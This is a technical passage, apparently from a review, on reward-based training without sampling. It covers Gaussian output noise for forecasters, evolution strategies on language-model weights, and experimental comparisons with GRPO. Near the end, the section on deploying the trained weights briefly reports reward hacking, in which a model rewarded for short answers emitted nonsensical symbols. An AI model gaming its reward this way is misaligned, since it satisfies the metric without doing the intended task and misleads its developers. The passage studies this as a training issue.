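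The class probabilities express the classifier's confidence if it stays in use in deployment, but they disappear if the developer keeps only the encoder. Xu and colleagues omit the KL penalty on the grounds that there may be no reference model. They could have created one by first training a classifier on the original encoder, and the penalty would then be a simple sum over classes. The penalty would still not preserve whatever else the embedding represents.

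### Noise around the prediction

For a numerical output, the trainer can treat the prediction as the mean of a Gaussian and draw $\hat y=f_\theta(x)+\sigma z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat y,x)\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\hat y-f_\theta(x)}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

Backpropagation still works through the predictor, so only the reward has to be treated as a black box. Silvestri and colleagues use this construction and add the noise only during training.

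With $\sigma=10$ in the depot example, about 31% of the draws around Monday's forecast exceed 100 and earn the reward, and expected reward rises by 0.035 for each parcel added to the forecast. On Tuesday the slope is only about 0.00001 in magnitude. Training therefore corrects Monday's forecast, which led to a bad decision, and leaves Tuesday's almost unchanged.

The noise serves no purpose in deployment, and it can distort what the model learns. Once Monday's forecast reaches 101, the depot books the right number of vans, but 46% of the noisy draws still fall below the threshold. Training on that day alone would keep raising the forecast towards 150, where the draws are least likely to lead to a wrong booking. The bookings would be right, but the forecast would mislead anyone who used it for another purpose. Silvestri and colleagues explain that reducing the noise brings the training objective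 closer to the true one but makes its gradients less informative, and they let the model learn how much noise to use.

Their experiments support the construction for discontinuous rewards. Specialised methods did slightly better than the Gaussian method when the unknown quantities affected only an optimiser's objective, but the Gaussian method matched or beat them when the unknown quantities affected the optimiser's constraints. The Gaussian method also worked on a nonlinear combinatorial problem to which no existing method applied. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) gives the practice some theoretical support by proving convergence to the best deterministic policy under certain assumptions. It also shows how to choose the noise level, taking the deployed policy's performance into account.

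*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues, 2026) applies PPO and GRPO to a transformer that forecasts stock returns, treating the forecast as an action drawn from a policy. The policy is presumably a Gaussian centred on the network's output, because the code builds on the CleanRL library, whose standard version for continuous actions uses one. The reward is $2e^{-\text{MSE}}-1$, where MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast.

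This reward is smooth, and its gradient is

$$-2e^{-\text{MSE}}\,\nabla_\theta\text{MSE}.$$

For each forecast, that is the supervised gradient with less weight on large errors. A trainer could compute it directly instead of estimating it from random samples, which adds noise.

The measured gains were small. With half the encoder's layers frozen, GRPO lowered the error from 0.202 to 0.195 on financial companies and from 0.120 to 0.118 on industrial companies, and left it at 0.124 on technology companies. PPO barely changed the error. Gains were larger when a model was fine-tuned on a new sector. For example, the error fell from 0.256 to 0.189 when a model trained on financial companies was fine-tuned on technology companies. But the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so the gain may come from seeing the new sector's data rather than from reinforcement learning.

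*TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better argument for using rewards in forecasting. It argues that supervised fine-tuning can overfit to the particular history in the training data, while learning from a model's own varied forecasts may generalise better. It reports higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning across several forecasting tasks. Its forecasters already predict a distribution, so the noise describes real uncertainty about the future, and both the GRPO ratio and a KL penalty can be computed from that distribution.

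When the trainer adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ to the predictions, the KL penalty is the squared distance between the new and original predictions divided by $2\sigma^2$, much as it is for a sampler's Gaussian steps. Moving a forecast from 95 to 105 gives a penalty of 0.5 if $\sigma=10$ and 50 if $\sigma=1$. The penalty can keep predictions near the original ones, but its size depends on a noise level that the trainer chose for exploration.

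Variance limits the construction to fairly small outputs. For a linear reward, reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes one more draw than there are values in the output, as in the earlier comparison with pathwise gradients. That is 2 draws for a forecast of one value, 97 for a forecast of 96 values and 16,385 for a 128 by 128 map. A trainer can reduce the problem by scoring parts of the output separately, as *TimeRFT* does with short stretches of a forecast.

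### Noise in the weights

Evolution strategies add the noise to the model's parameters. The trainer makes many slightly different copies of the model, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. Let $F(\theta)$ be the reward of a model with parameters $\theta$, averaged over inputs. The objective is the average reward of the perturbed copies:

$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

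To find its gradient, treat the perturbed parameters $w=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ as the action. They follow a Gaussian with mean $\theta$, so the gradient of their log-density is $(w-\theta)/\sigma^2=\epsilon/\sigma$. The log-derivative identity then gives

$$\nabla_\theta F_\sigma=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\epsilon_i ,$$

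where $R_i$ is the reward of copy $i$. This is a policy gradient in which the policy chooses weights, so the model's outputs need no probabilities. The model itself does not even have to be differentiable, because training uses only forward passes.

The variance looks prohibitive. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate it for a single weight matrix of $m$ by $n$ numbers when the reward is locally linear. If $g$ is the true gradient and the trainer tests $N$ random directions, each with both signs, the expected squared error is

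$$\frac{mn+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

The variance depends on the number of weights, even if the model outputs a single number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take nearly 17 million directions.

### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per update. They stored the random seeds instead of the perturbations and standardised the rewards within each group. Every copy used greedy decoding, so each was a deterministic predictor and all the variation came from the weights. The table shows accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

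| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

This is the best evidence that a reward can train a large model that does no sampling. Evolution strategies' lead over GRPO is less certain. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison on two models and found that they had no large advantage, scoring within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO. It suggests that differences in GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation could explain the conflicting results.

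*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, using the same amount of computation for each. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO raised a small reasoning model's single-attempt accuracy from 47.7% to 52.9%, and evolution strategies raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts, evolution strategies solved slightly more problems than GRPO, 78.9% compared with 78.0%. A model that returns a single answer gets only one attempt, so the single-attempt comparison matters more here.

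So few copies are probably enough because errors along most directions in a large model's parameter space barely affect the reward. The measurements of Ba and colleagues fit this explanation. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet undoing most of the small changes left accuracy on the trained task broadly stable. Larger models also needed fewer copies. Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered training reward by 3.5 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

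*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which reduces the computation by perturbing each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices, often just a column and a row. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this adds only 0.098% to the variance for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The average update is no longer exactly the gradient of the smoothed reward, and they construct a case in which it pushes the model away from an optimum. But in their tests on parts of a real language model, the average update stayed closely aligned with the true gradient.

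They also dropped EGGROLL's pairing, in which two copies test each perturbation with opposite signs, and instead used single copies with the rest of the group as a baseline. In the same running time, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 79.1% on school arithmetic, compared with 71.2% for ordinary EGGROLL.

### Deploying and restraining the trained weights

The developer deploys the central weights without noise. The noise still affects which weights training finds, because training with it favors regions where nearby models also do well. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes the reward harder to hack, since an isolated flaw will rarely survive small changes to the weights. When they rewarded short answers, GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced nonsensical symbols, while evolution strategies did not. This result comes from one task, and the noise would not protect against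 a flaw that nearby models share. Training can also be sensitive to the noise level. Kaya and Hashemi found that raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in smaller models.

A KL penalty between the two Gaussians over weights is easy to define as $\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma^2$, but distance between weights is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports that evolution strategies damage earlier abilities, and earlier work has blamed the large movement of the weights. Ba and colleagues found that models mostly kept their performance on other tasks despite that movement, and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

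A more useful penalty would compare outputs. Since the reward can be a black box, a trainer could subtract from it the squared difference between a copy's predictions and the original model's on the same inputs. For a forecaster or an encoder, this requires no probabilities. Such a penalty follows from the estimator, but the language-model experiments did not test it. Qiu and colleagues measured the KL divergence of their models' outputs but did not penalise it.

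The estimator should work for any predictor that a developer can run and score. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026), for example, applies EGGROLL to networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. But the large-model results come from language models, which developers could also have trained with a policy gradient by sampling tokens. The method still needs a comparable test on large forecasters, encoders and vision models that output numbers directly, preferably with a reward that supervised training cannot use.
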